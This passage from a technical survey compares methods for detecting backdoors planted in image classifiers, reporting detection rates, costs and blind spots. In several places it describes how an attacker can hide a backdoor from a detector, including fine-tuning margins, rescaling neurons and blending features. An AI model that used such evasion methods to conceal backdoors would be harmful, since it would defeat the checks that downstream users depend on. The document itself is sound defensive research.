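An alarm from the additive search is stronger evidence of a backdoor than one from the patch search, so the user should record which search raised the alarm. A classifier with a patch trigger was about ten times as likely as a clean classifier to set off the patch search. The additive search detected 94% of additive triggers and its false-alarm rate was probably below 2%, so the corresponding ratio was probably above 45.

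### Why the test missed some backdoors

All nine missed additive triggers were in classifiers for CIFAR-100, STL-10 and TinyImageNet. The additive search made no errors on the 85 attacked classifiers for the other three datasets, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The likely cause is that the search found ordinary adversarial perturbations, each fitted to a single image, before it found anything resembling the trigger.

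The three datasets with misses each have 500 training images per class, compared with at least 5,000 for the other three. A network trained on fewer images may be easier to fool one image at a time, which would fit this explanation, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of training-set size.

Image size may also matter. The Euclidean norm of the chessboard trigger grows with the width of the image, from 0.46 on a 32×32 colour image to 1.4 at 96×96 and 3.2 at 224×224, a common size for photographs, although the pattern is equally faint at each size. The smallest perturbation that fools a network on one image need not grow at the same rate. On large images, the search may therefore be more likely to find an ordinary perturbation first, unless the network has learned a much smaller substitute for the trigger.

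The test can also miss a backdoor that works on only 70% of a class, because ET may then be about 0.7², or 0.49.

### Several classes and several attacks

Xiang and colleagues also applied ET to classifiers with more than two classes, using the full CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 datasets and one, two or three attacks per classifier. They compared the largest ET of any class with 1/2 and concluded that the method also works for these classifiers when there are several attacks.

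On the ten five-class problems with two attacks each, ET detected all ten attacked classifiers, the MAD rule detected two, and the order-statistic test detected none.

Ten classifiers are enough to show that ET is better than the other two rules in this setting, but they give only a rough estimate of its detection rate. A detector that detects 75% of such attacks would detect all ten about 6% of the time.

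*UMD*, the 2023 paper on attacks with several source and target classes, confirms that the older rules have trouble with such attacks. Neural Cleanse and the pairwise additive detector had some success when all the source classes shared one target, but mostly failed with several targets. K-Arm did better, but only with a threshold set on labelled examples. Even then, its average detection rate was 17% lower than UMD's on CIFAR-10, 4% lower on German traffic signs and 8% lower on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs.

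### How many images to use

In a two-class test, the estimate of ET from N images is an average over N(N − 1) ordered pairs, or 380 pairs for 20 images. Two images give only two pairs, so the estimate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the test raises an alarm only if transfer occurs in both directions.

A simple model covers the cases between these extremes. Suppose one pattern activates the backdoor on a certain share of images, and perturbations transfer between two images only if the pattern works on both. If it works on k of the N images, the estimate is k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1)). The table shows how large k must be to trigger an alarm, and how often a random sample of images would reach that value.

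| Clean images of the class | Images the pattern must flip | Detection if it works on 90% of the class | Detection if it works on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81% | 64% |
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 74% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 68% |
| 15 | 11 | 99% | 84% |
| 20 | 15 | 99% | 80% |

These are calculated probabilities, not experimental results. The last column rises and falls because the required number of images must be a whole number. For example, 8 out of 10 is a stricter requirement than 11 out of 15. For a backdoor that works on nearly every image, five images are already useful, and going from 15 to 20 makes almost no difference.

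A very small sample can also cause false alarms. Suppose that in a clean class 10% of pairs have mutual transfer and 60% have none, which gives a true ET of 0.25. With two images, the user has a 10% chance of drawing a mutual pair and getting a false alarm. With 20 images, the estimate averages over 190 pairs and will seldom exceed 0.5. Twenty images per class is a sensible default for a two-class task if the user has them.

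Each test pools images from every class except the one being tested, so the user needs fewer images per class when there are more classes. In a ten-class task, three images per class give 27 images for each test. More images per class won't help much against a backdoor with a single source class, because that class's share of the pool stays the same.

### Why the patience setting matters little

In principle, the patience τ could affect the result in either direction.

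Suppose each new search for image A has an 80% chance of finding a perturbation that also flips image B, as it might in a target class. One search would miss the transfer 20% of the time, but five independent searches would all miss it only 0.03% of the time, so a few repetitions are enough.

In a clean class, each search might have a 5% chance of finding a transfer. Five independent searches would then find at least one 23% of the time, and twenty would 64% of the time. If the searches really were independent, a very high τ could push a clean class above the threshold.

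Repeated searches for the same image usually return similar perturbations, because they start close to the same point and minimise the same quantity. These perturbations flip much the same images, so repetitions after the first search change the estimate little in either kind of class. A user has no strong reason to depart from the published value of 4, and raising it is a poor way to look for a backdoor that the first few searches missed.

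### Computation

The bound on the cost is O(K³N²Tτ), where K is the number of classes, N the number of clean images per class, and T the maximum number of gradient steps in one search. It follows from counting searches:

1. The user tests K possible target classes.
2. For each one, the pool contains (K − 1)N images, and the user searches for perturbations for every one of them.
3. For a single image, the transferable set can grow at most once for each other image in the pool. In the worst case, each new member arrives just before the patience runs out, which takes about (K − 1)Nτ searches.
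4. Each search takes up to T steps.

Multiplying these gives K · (K − 1)N · (K − 1)Nτ · T, which grows as K³N²Tτ.

The test usually needs far fewer searches than the bound allows. With two classes, 20 images per class and τ at 4, the bound is 80 searches per image, or 3,200 for the classifier. If the first search finds every transfer, the user stops after five searches per image, or 200 in total. This should usually happen, because a perturbation that activates the backdoor flips most of the pool at once, while one that doesn't flips very few images.

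With ten classes, 20 images per class and five searches per image, there are 9,000 searches and the bound is about 1.3 million. With three images per class, there are 1,350 searches and the bound is about 29,000. Using fewer images is therefore an effective way to save time when there are more classes.

Wang and colleagues timed two of the older group searches on a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier, using one RTX 3090 graphics processor. Neural Cleanse took 308 seconds on average, and the pairwise additive detector took 343. Their Neural Cleanse runs used ten images per class, so one step of all ten searches processed 900 images. An ET test with three images per class and five searches per image processes 1,350 per step, so it should take minutes on similar hardware if the user runs many single-image searches in parallel. Each search may also need fewer steps, because it can stop as soon as its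 image changes class.

Running time becomes a problem with hundreds of classes. Neural Cleanse took 3.1 hours per classifier on TinyImageNet with one image per class. With the same images and five searches per image, ET would process five times as many images per step, which would take more than 15 hours if the number of steps were the same. Drawing a fixed pool of 20 images from the other classes for each test would reduce the number of searches from 199,000 to about 20,000, but the pool would leave out most of the possible source classes.

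### How far the results apply

In the 2022 experiments, poisoned images made up between 9% and 29% of the target class. Attackers can succeed with much less; the face-recognition attack poisoned only about one image in ten thousand. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) warns that a low poisoning rate can leave a working backdoor with too weak a signal for detectors that look for outliers. ET uses a fixed threshold instead, but it also depends on the backdoor being easy for the search to find. If the network learned the trigger from only a few examples, it may respond only to something close to the full pattern, and ordinary perturbations would then be smaller than the one needed to activate the backdoor.

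MM-BD can detect fewer backdoored classifiers at lower poisoning rates, partly because the backdoors are weaker. Wang and colleagues tested it on clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters images from the target class but keeps their labels. At a poisoning rate of 25%, the trigger worked 94% of the time and MM-BD detected all ten backdoored classifiers. At 6%, the trigger worked 88% of the time and MM-BD detected eight. At 1.5%, the trigger worked 65% of the time and MM-BD detected six. Testing ET at several poisoning rates, with the trigger's success rate held constant, would show whether its detection rate depends on heavy poisoning.

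The experiments also used small images and networks of the time, such as the 18-layer ResNet, so they give little direct evidence about models a user might download today that have newer architectures and take larger images.

Later comparisons have done little to fill these gaps. MM-BD's main experiments included six other detectors and UMD's included five. Neither included ET, although Zhen Xiang, the ET paper's first author, worked on both. A comparison with UMD would have been natural because ET was also designed for attacks with several targets.

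More recent work by others has the same gap. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists the ET paper among its references. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) compares its detector with seven others, including Neural Cleanse and MM-BD but not ET, on 232 clean and 1,350 backdoored classifiers.

In that benchmark, the detectors also had help that a downstream user lacks. The researchers tuned the older methods' thresholds on a separate collection that included 65 clean and 970 backdoored models, choosing each one to detect as many backdoors as possible with fewer than 5% false alarms. Running ET on the benchmark's classifiers with its threshold left at 1/2 would be a better test of its main advantage. The 232 clean classifiers would also be enough to measure a false-alarm rate near 10% to within about four percentage points.

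## Inspecting a classifier with no clean images at all

The searches described so far put a candidate trigger into images of the kind the classifier handles. A user who has no such images can generate substitutes from the classifier itself and run a search on those, or use a detection statistic that needs no images. Searching with generated images may still give an estimate of the trigger. The image-free statistics are usually faster, and most make no assumption about the embedding function, but many return only a verdict and a suspected target class.

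### Generating images from the classifier

Model inversion keeps a trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of an image by gradient ascent until the network assigns the image to a chosen class with high probability. This reverses training, which adjusts the weights while the images stay fixed. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart described model inversion in 2015 as an attack on privacy, because the resulting images can reveal what the training data looked like.

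Chen, Fu, Zhao and Koushanfar applied it to backdoors in DeepInspect (2019), which has three stages:

1. Generate a set of images for every class by model inversion, with extra constraints that make them look more natural.
2. Train a second network, a conditional generator, which takes a class as input and produces a candidate trigger for it.
3. Compare the sizes of the triggers and look for a class whose trigger is unusually small.

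DeepInspect uses one generator for all the classes, so the user doesn't have to run a separate search for each. But as *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* points out, the user has to train an additional model, and the verdict still depends on the size of the trigger. DeepInspect therefore doesn't help with a two-class task, where the user has only two sizes to compare.

Detection also depends on how well the generated images substitute for real ones. A network can assign a high probability to inputs that look nothing like the class, and this is more likely for photographs than for handwritten digits. A pattern that changes the predicted class of such inputs may not do so for real images.

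### The transferability test on generated images

Xiang and colleagues tested whether expected transferability (ET) needs realistic images. They used their 20 two-class MNIST tasks, each with one attacked and one clean classifier, and generated images with a simpler version of DeepInspect's inversion step. They started from a black image with a little random noise, adjusted the pixels to raise the probability of the chosen class, and stopped once it passed 0.9. Without DeepInspect's extra constraints, most of the images don't look like typical digits. They then ran the additive version of the ET test on these images, keeping the threshold at 1/2.

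ET separated the target classes from the others even more clearly than it had with real digits. One target class fell below the threshold, and another was close to it.

The paper reports 60 target classes and 20 non-target classes, but its description of the attacks implies the reverse. Each of the 20 attacked classifiers had one backdoor, which makes 20 target classes. The other class in each of those classifiers and both classes in the 20 clean ones make 60 non-target classes. On that count, the test detected 19 of 20 backdoors, or 95%. With real images, it had detected all 20, although the separation was less clear.

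Atypical images may help because they have little in common. Two real 3s have strokes in similar places, so a perturbation that causes one to be misclassified may do the same to the other. Generated images can lie anywhere in the space of possible inputs, so a perturbation fitted to one should seldom work on another, which would lower ET for clean classes.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that generated images could also raise ET for target classes. If a generated image is far from anything the network classifies as the other digit, an ordinary perturbation has to be large to change its class. The trigger could then be the smallest perturbation that changes the class of each image, so it would belong to every image's solution set and ET would be 1.

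Neither explanation has direct experimental support, and the stopping rule gives some reason to doubt that generated images need large perturbations. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. In a two-class network, a probability of 0.9 means that the chosen class's logit is higher than the other's by ln 9, or about 2.2. For a real image classified with 99.99% confidence, the gap is about 9.2. An image that only just passes 0.9 may therefore be close enough to the boundary between the classes for a small perturbation to move it across.

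The result may not hold for photographs. The trigger has to work on the generated images, which is more likely on MNIST because real digits have black backgrounds and the generated images start out black. A photograph classifier is not trained on images that resemble noise and contain the trigger. Images generated from similar starting points could also be nearly alike, in which case almost any perturbation would transfer between them and a clean class could have a high ET. This doesn't seem to have happened on MNIST. Xiang and colleagues leave more complicated images to future work.

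### Maximising the responses of neurons

An image generated for the target class may contain something like the trigger, because adding such a pattern is an easy way to raise the class's probability. Some detectors look for this effect directly.

Wang and colleagues' 2020 paper, which introduced the cosine-similarity test, also contains a data-free detector. It relies on the observation that some neurons in a backdoored network can respond unusually strongly. The user searches for inputs that produce such responses and checks which class benefits:

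1. Take a seed image, which can be random noise.
2. Search for a mask and patch contents that maximise Σ wᵢ · rᵢ(x′) − λ · (sum of the mask values). Here x′ is the seed with the patch, and rᵢ is the response of neuron i in the second-to-last layer. The weights wᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The search adjusts them too, so it can concentrate on the neurons that matter most.
3. Record how much the patch raises the logit of each class.
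4. Repeat with other seeds, average the increases for each class, and flag a class if its average exceeds a threshold.

In one backdoored network, the patches raised the target class's logit by at least 600 for each of ten inputs. In a clean network, no logit rose by more than 10.

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on ten backdoored and ten clean networks, using CIFAR-10 and a nine-class subset of ImageNet. Its AUC, the probability that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.99 whether the seeds were real images or noise. With any threshold from 55 to 400, the detector flagged more than 85% of the backdoored networks and fewer than 10% of the clean ones.

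The patches from backdoored networks often showed the shape of the attacker's trigger, though sometimes in a different colour or position. Those from clean networks looked like random noise. A user can therefore inspect the patch as well as the score.

The detector was less reliable for weak backdoors. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the trigger worked 82% of the time and the detector's AUC was 0.94. At 0.5%, the trigger worked 30% of the time and the AUC fell to 0.70.

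Since the threshold applies to each class separately, the method could work with two classes, but these tests used nine or ten. The typical size of a network's logits also depends on its architecture and training. Wang and colleagues could tell that 55 to 400 was a good range because they had clean and backdoored networks to compare, which the downstream user does not have.

### MM-BD: the largest margin for each class

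MM-BD uses neither a seed image nor a patch. For each class, it looks for the input that the network assigns to that class most decisively. If g_c(x) is the logit of class c for an input x, the margin is the lead of class c over its closest rival:

margin of c = g_c(x) − largest g_k(x) among the other classes k

The full procedure is:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Raise the margin of class c by gradient ascent, keeping every pixel in the permitted range, until the improvement becomes negligible.
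3. Repeat from other random starts, 30 in the experiments, and keep the largest margin found.
4. Do the same for every class.
5. Set aside the largest of the K margins, r_max, and fit a Gamma distribution to the other K − 1.
6. Calculate p as in the order-statistic test, but with K − 1 as the exponent: p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K − 1), where G is the fitted cumulative distribution. If p is below 0.05, report a backdoor and name the class with the largest margin as the target.

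The target class should have the largest margin because the same trigger appears in every poisoned image, whereas the natural features of a class vary. Birds, for example, differ in species, pose and lighting. Wang and colleagues argue that the network overfits to the repeated trigger, which raises the target's logit and lowers the logits of the other classes.

A linear network shows part of the reason. Let the logit of class c be w_c · x, and suppose the network classifies every training image with a margin of at least τ. For a clean image x from source class s, this means

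(w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ

When the attacker adds the trigger v and changes the label to t, it means

(w_t − w_s) · (x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two inequalities gives (w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ. If τ is 5, the trigger has to cancel a lead of 5 for the source class and create a lead of 5 for the target, so it contributes at least 10. This doesn't prove that the target has the largest margin, because an ordinary class can also have inputs with margins far above the minimum. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental.

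Subtracting the highest competing logit during the search also helps avoid false alarms. In a clean TinyImageNet network, maximising only the logit of "plunger" also produced a high logit for "drumstick", probably because the objects look alike, so the margin was small. If many classes have such neighbours, a class without one looks like an outlier and causes a false alarm.

### MM-BD's results

The table shows how often MM-BD detected the backdoor and named the correct target. Most figures come from 30 classifiers each, but some come from only 10. The blended patch is a noise patch that the attacker mixes into the image at 20% strength.

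| Dataset | Clean classifiers flagged | Chessboard | Single pixel | Noise patch | One-colour patch | Blended patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine source classes | 13% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, one source class | 13% | 87% | 83% | 90% | 77% | 87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (43 classes) | 10% | 73% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
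| TinyImageNet | 0% | not tested | not tested | 90% | not tested | not tested |

MM-BD's main advantage over a trigger search is that its detections aren't limited to one way of embedding the trigger. On CIFAR-10, it also detected all ten WaNet attacks, which warp the image, and eight of ten attacks that use a different pattern for each image. The faint chessboard was the hardest trigger to detect when there were many classes. An inspection took 27 seconds for CIFAR-10 and about eight minutes for TinyImageNet, compared with 3.1 hours for Neural Cleanse on TinyImageNet.

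The false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was well above the intended 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to estimating the null distribution from only nine margins. Lowering the threshold on p to 0.005 removed the false alarms in their tests but reduced detection on CIFAR-10 from 91.3% to 82.3%. A user who can easily get another classifier might prefer the original threshold.

An unbalanced training set can also cause a false alarm. On a subset of CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images in every class except trucks, MM-BD tolerated a moderate surplus of truck images but flagged clean networks when the surplus was severe. The downstream user can't count the training images, so an alarm for a class that is probably very common deserves some caution.

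An attacker who controls the training can hide the backdoor. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored network to reduce the target class's largest margin and raise the other classes' largest margins. The trigger still worked 96% of the time, and p rose to 0.34, far above the threshold. The network's clean accuracy was 88.75%, slightly below normal, and one pass through the training data took almost 11 hours.

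With two classes, MM-BD fails, as the order-statistic test does, because only one value is left for estimating the null distribution. A fixed threshold on the margin wouldn't solve this, because the margin's scale depends on how the vendor trained the network. Wang and colleagues trained five backdoored networks with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the network learns from any one example. All classes' margins shrank considerably. MM-BD still detected all five networks by comparing classes, but a threshold chosen for ordinary networks might have missed them.

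Clean reference models would help. In ten CIFAR-10 classifiers where every class was a target, the margins were almost perfectly separable from those of ten clean classifiers. Without reference models or images, the only remaining option for a two-class task is ET on generated images, which Xiang and colleagues have tested only on digits.

### Starting inside the network, or from unrelated images

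MM-BD has to search over every pixel and send each candidate through the whole network. According to *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), FreeEagle (2023) instead optimises artificial inputs to the later part of the network, which consists of half of the feature extractor and the classifier that follows. It maximises the logit of each class in turn and looks for outliers. The user needs no images but has to compare classes, and the artificial internal values don't show what the trigger looks like.

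TRODO (2024) uses images from outside the classifier's domain, such as photographs of animals for a network that classifies traffic signs. A good classifier should have low confidence on these images. The user makes small adversarial changes to each image and measures how much they raise the network's confidence that the image belongs to one of the known classes. A backdoor should make this increase larger, because it creates regions where the network is confident about inputs that don't resemble any class. The method doesn't assume a particular trigger or a single target class, but it still requires a calibrated threshold for how large an increase is suspicious.

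### Looking only at the last layer

The fastest recent detectors examine little more than the network's final layer. This layer takes a list of features h from the rest of the network and computes a logit for each class i:

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

During poisoning, the network has to make the target's logit the largest whenever the trigger's features are present. It can do this by increasing some of the target's weights wᵢ, its bias bᵢ, or both.

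*DFBScanner*, Yu and colleagues' detector, looks for these changes without running the network. It calculates several measures of how unusual each class's weights and bias are, combines them into a score, and flags the highest-scoring class as the suspected target. One measure would not be enough, because the target class had clearly larger weights in some of the CIFAR-10 networks they examined, but in a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger its bias stood out instead.

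On a benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored models, DFBScanner detected 97.17%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.95%. The data-free detectors it was compared with detected less than 64.08%. An inspection takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor. However, DFBScanner compares its scores with a predefined distribution of clean scores, so a user has to trust that this distribution suits a classifier with an unfamiliar task or architecture.

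HTell, the detector in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, feeds random values into the network's head, the final block, which turns features into logits. It first runs noise images through the rest of the network to find the usual range of the features. If the features are never negative, HTell draws each probe value uniformly between 0 and 1. If they can be positive or negative, it uses a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of at least a third of the largest value observed. It then looks for a class whose responses are abnormally strong or frequent.

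For a head with a single linear layer, uniform probes give class i an average logit of half the sum of its weights, plus its bias. With 512 features, a backdoor that raises the target's weights by an average of 0.01 raises the target's average logit by 2.56. With probes centred on zero, the average logit is just the bias, and larger weights widen the spread of the logits. HTell is therefore sensitive to much the same changes as DFBScanner, though it can also probe heads with several layers.

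HTell detected 99.03% of more than 6,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of more than 700 clean ones, taking an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model. It needs no images, reference models or gradients. The benchmark covered 14 architectures and 21 types of attack, far more than the MM-BD experiments did, but the figures come from HTell's developers.

Both methods are vulnerable because they examine only part of the network. If the last hidden layer uses ReLU, an attacker can often multiply one neuron's output by 10 and divide the weights applied to it by 10. This changes the final-layer weights and the responses to random probes but leaves every prediction the same, so an attacker might use it to disguise a backdoor with almost no effort. MM-BD's margins would not change, because they depend only on how the complete network responds to images.

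### What each method requires

In the table, "several" means that the method compares classes and needs enough classes without a backdoor to establish what is normal. The image counts are from the published experiments.

| Method | Images from the domain | Classes needed | Reference models needed | Returns a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | About 10 per class | Several | No | Yes |
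| Pairwise additive search | 10 to 100 per class | Several | No | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 1 to 5 per class | Tested with nine or more | To check the threshold | Yes |
| CBD | 100 to 500 per class | Tested with ten or more | Yes, trained by the user | No |
| ET, real images | 20 per class for two classes, 3 for ten | Two | No | Yes, one per image |
| ET, generated images | None | Two, tested only on digits | No | Yes, one per image |
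| DeepInspect | None | Several | No | Yes |
| Data-free TrojanNet detector | None | Tested with nine or more | To check the threshold | Yes, approximately |
| MM-BD | None | Several | No | No |
| FreeEagle | None | Several | No | No |
| DFBScanner | None | Several | Uses a predefined clean distribution | No |
| HTell | None | Several | No | No |

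## Triggers the search was not built to find

These methods rely on assumptions that an attacker doesn't have to follow. The user has to choose a formula for the trigger before searching for it. The additive search assumes that the attacker added one fixed pattern to every image, and the patch search assumes that they pasted one small patch in one position. The decision rules add assumptions about the classes, such as that there is only one target class or that the trigger works on every source class.

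*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) measured how a wrong assumption about the trigger affects detection. For each of five kinds of backdoor, they mixed 20 backdoored networks with 20 clean ones and ran Neural Cleanse and ABS, the detector that stimulates neurons. They ran ABS once with a patch formula and once with a formula for colour filters. The table shows the share of the 40 networks that each detector classified correctly, so guessing would score about 50%.

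| Detector | Patch, all source classes | Patch, one source class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | Warp (WaNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS, patch formula | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, filter formula | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |

Each detector does well on the triggers its formula describes and not much better than guessing on most of the others. Even among filters, the filter formula describes only those that change pixel values linearly, so it fits the Nashville filter but not Toaster.

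### What the standard search returns

A photo filter used as a trigger changes nearly every pixel, by an amount that depends on the pixel's own value. WaNet's trigger bends the image slightly, so the change follows the outlines of whatever the picture shows. A patch can imitate either only by covering much of the image. When Cheng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a WaNet network, it returned a pattern too large to distinguish from natural features of the target class. Most networks will classify any image as a cat if a large enough picture of a cat is pasted onto it, so Neural Cleanse does not treat a pattern of that size as suspicious and passes the network as clean.

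In an input-aware attack, a second network computes a different trigger for each image. The standard search looks for a single pattern that works on all the clean images, but the attacker never trained the classifier to respond to such a pattern. The search therefore tends to return an ordinary pattern for the target class, about as large as those for the other classes.

**Visible objects.** An attacker can use an everyday object as the trigger, such as sunglasses on a face or a tennis ball beside a dog, and put it wherever it looks natural in each picture. An additive search is poorly suited to an opaque object, and a patch search has to use one position for every picture. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) reports that Neural Cleanse detected only two of nine such attacks, even with its size penalty tuned separately for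 each one. Each attack had a single source class, which probably explains most of the misses. In the two attacks that Neural Cleanse detected, the trigger also worked on classes the attacker hadn't poisoned.

**Some backdoors affect only certain source classes.** As explained earlier, a per-class search returns a large pattern for the target class of such a backdoor. Neural Cleanse therefore scores only 53% on these backdoors, as the table shows, while ABS, which checks pairs of classes, scores 83%.

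In an all-to-all attack, the trigger's target depends on the source class, with each class sent to the next one on the list. Every class is a target, so the anomaly index has no normal class for comparison. A search over pairs of source and target classes can find the small triggers, but the order-statistic test may still fail. With ten classes, ten pairs have a backdoor, but the test leaves only nine pairs out of the null distribution. At least one backdoored pair therefore remains in that distribution and stretches its tail.

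### Fixing the size and measuring the success rate

Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate and looks for the smallest patch that reaches it. For triggers that are visible objects, Xiang and colleagues instead fix the patch size and measure the largest fraction of images that such a patch can cause to be misclassified. They call this the maximum achievable misclassification fraction.

The method depends on the backdoored network responding to the trigger object anywhere in the image, and to just part of the object. The network learns to respond to it anywhere if the attacker puts it in a different place in each poisoned image. Randomly placed objects had success rates between 84% and 99% in the nine attacks, apart from the sunglasses, which the researchers always put on the face. After the researchers cropped the objects to 64% of their original size, the triggers still worked on 40% to 96%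 of the images. A small square in any position should therefore be enough to set off the backdoor.

The user carries out these steps:

1. Choose an ordered pair of classes, s and t, and a square whose width is between 8% and 22% of the image's width.
2. Put the square in the same position on every clean image of class s, and use gradient descent to find the contents that maximise the sum of p(t | x′), the probabilities that the network assigns to class t.
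3. Record the share of those images that the network now classifies as t.
4. Repeat for each width in the range and average the shares.
5. Do the same for every pair, and report a backdoor if the largest average exceeds a threshold π.

For a 32×32 image, the five squares are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 pixels wide. If they moved 50%, 80%, 95%, 100% and 100% of the images, the average would be 85%.

Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the nine attacked networks from their clean counterparts, and the pair with the largest average was always the one the attacker had chosen. The experiments covered five datasets and five architectures. Nine attacked networks is a small sample, and a method that misses a quarter of such attacks would still detect all nine about 8% of the time. The researchers also found the working range for π on the same networks they used to test the method.

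The rule judges each pair of classes separately, so it doesn't need many classes, although the smallest task in the experiments had six. It needs more images than most searches. The main tests used 200 per class for the ten-class datasets of small images, but only nine per class for faces. With ten or fewer images per class on CIFAR-10, a small square could move nearly all of them to another class in a clean network, causing a false alarm. Two classes that look alike can cause a false alarm for the same reason.

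The method can also miss backdoors whose trigger depends on its position. Xiang and colleagues trained one network with a butterfly always in the bottom left corner. The trigger worked on 99.7% of test images in that position, 47.8% when they moved it up by one row, 14.4% when they moved it right by one column, and 4.1% in random positions. Searching with a square in the top left corner would probably miss such a backdoor. Neural Cleanse does not have this weakness because it adjusts the position of its mask during the search, so the two methods complement each other.

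### Searching among the network's features

A warp changes each image's pixels differently, but it may have the same effect inside the network. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) examined the last convolutional layer of networks with six kinds of backdoor. The neurons most closely tied to the backdoor had similar activation values across most images with a trigger, whatever else the images showed. Their detector, FeatureRE, searches for a set of neurons with this property.

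Split the network into A, which turns an image into features, and B, which turns the features into a class. FeatureRE looks for a mask m over the features and an image-altering function F that

minimise the average of L(B((1 − m) · A(x) + m · c), t)

Here L is the classification loss, t is the possible target class, and c is the average of the features A(F(x)) over the altered images. The search replaces a few features with their values in c, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks whether the network now outputs t.

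F is a small neural network, so it can represent a filter, a warp or a trigger that varies with the image. Three constraints keep it from doing anything it likes:

- The altered image F(x) has to stay close to the original, which rules out painting an object of class t over the picture.
- The selected features have to take similar values in all the altered images.
- The mask can cover only a small part of the features, 5% by default.

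Calculating c from altered images prevents the search from choosing feature values that force the network to output t but that no real image produces.

The search alternates between improving F and improving m. It reports a backdoor if overwriting the features makes the classifier assign more than 80% of the images to t. This cut-off doesn't depend on the other classes, so the method could in principle work with only two classes, but the published tests used datasets with at least ten.

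Wang and colleagues compared FeatureRE with older searches on CIFAR-10, using ten clean images per class and 20 backdoored networks for each kind of trigger.

| Networks flagged, out of 20 | FeatureRE | K-Arm | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Filter | 18 | 0 | 13 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 18 | 9 | 11 |
| Different trigger per image | 19 | 2 | 3 |
| Clean networks | 1 | 0 | 0 |

FeatureRE also detected nine of ten all-to-all attacks, with one false alarm among ten clean networks. Its false-alarm rate is uncertain, because one false alarm in 20 is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 25%. The user has to set limits for the three constraints. Accuracy stayed at 90% or above when the researchers varied these limits, but looser limits produced more false alarms and tighter ones produced more misses.

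An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can train the network to mix the backdoor's features with the normal ones. This reduced FeatureRE's detection accuracy on patch backdoors from 98% to 65%. It also reduced the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a user might notice if they know what accuracy to expect.

### Searching for the transformation as well

Some triggers are easy to describe after a change of representation. A colour filter, for example, may be a complicated change to the pixels but a simple one in another coordinate system. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the patch formula but let the search choose the representation:

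x′ = Q((1 − m) · P(x) + m · u)

P converts the image to a new representation, the search pastes content u into it through a mask m, and Q converts the result back to pixels, giving x′. If P and Q leave the image unchanged, this is the ordinary patch formula. P and Q are neural networks, and the search trains them together with m and u so that the classifier assigns x′ to the target class.

A formula this flexible can also fool a clean network, because P and Q could learn to redraw every picture as a member of the target class. UNICORN therefore requires Q(P(x)) to be close to x, the mask to be small, and the altered image to look like the original on a standard measure of visual similarity. It also imposes a condition much like FeatureRE's. The network must still output the target class when about 10% of the features, chosen by the search, take their values from an image with the candidate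 trigger and the rest come from a different clean image.

UNICORN needs a small set of clean images and runs once for each class. Across eight attacks, including patches, filters, WaNet and one that reduces the number of colour levels, the recovered triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average. This differs from a detection rate, which also depends on how often the search succeeds in clean networks. UNICORN doesn't need to compare classes to reach a verdict, but the user has to set a limit for each constraint, and limits that suit small photographs may not suit other images.

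### Starting from the normal features

FeatureRE and UNICORN search directly for the backdoor's features, without prior knowledge of them. BTI-DBF (2024) starts with the features the network needs for normal classification. It uses clean images to learn a mask that keeps enough features to classify those images correctly, and treats the remaining features as possible carriers of a backdoor. It then trains a generator to alter images so that the normal features hardly change and the remaining ones change as much as possible. The generator doesn't need a target class in advance, so the user doesn't have to run a separate search for each class.

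This works best when the two sets of features are easy to separate. BAN (2024) adds a second source of evidence for cases where they aren't. It makes small changes to the network's weights, chosen to increase the error on clean images. In a backdoored network, these changes tend to activate the backdoor and push images towards the target class, whereas a clean network's errors are more scattered. This difference is harder to see with only two classes, because a misclassified image can only go to the other class.

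*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, by Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), avoids both image searches and generators. For each class k, it finds the smallest shift s that, when added to the last hidden layer's output, makes the network assign every clean image to k:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (h_i + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

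Here h_i is the hidden layer's output for image i, and w_j holds the final-layer weights for class j. For each rival class, only the hardest image matters, so 100 images and ten classes give nine constraints instead of 900. Standard convex optimisation software can solve this without searching for a pixel pattern.

The formula makes no assumption about how the attacker altered the images. However, the method flags a class whose shift is unusually small compared with the others, so it needs several classes. The shift has to work on every image, so one atypical image can make it much larger. For the same reason, a backdoor that works on only one source class may not stand out unless the user repeats the calculation for each source class.

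### Attacks with several sources and targets

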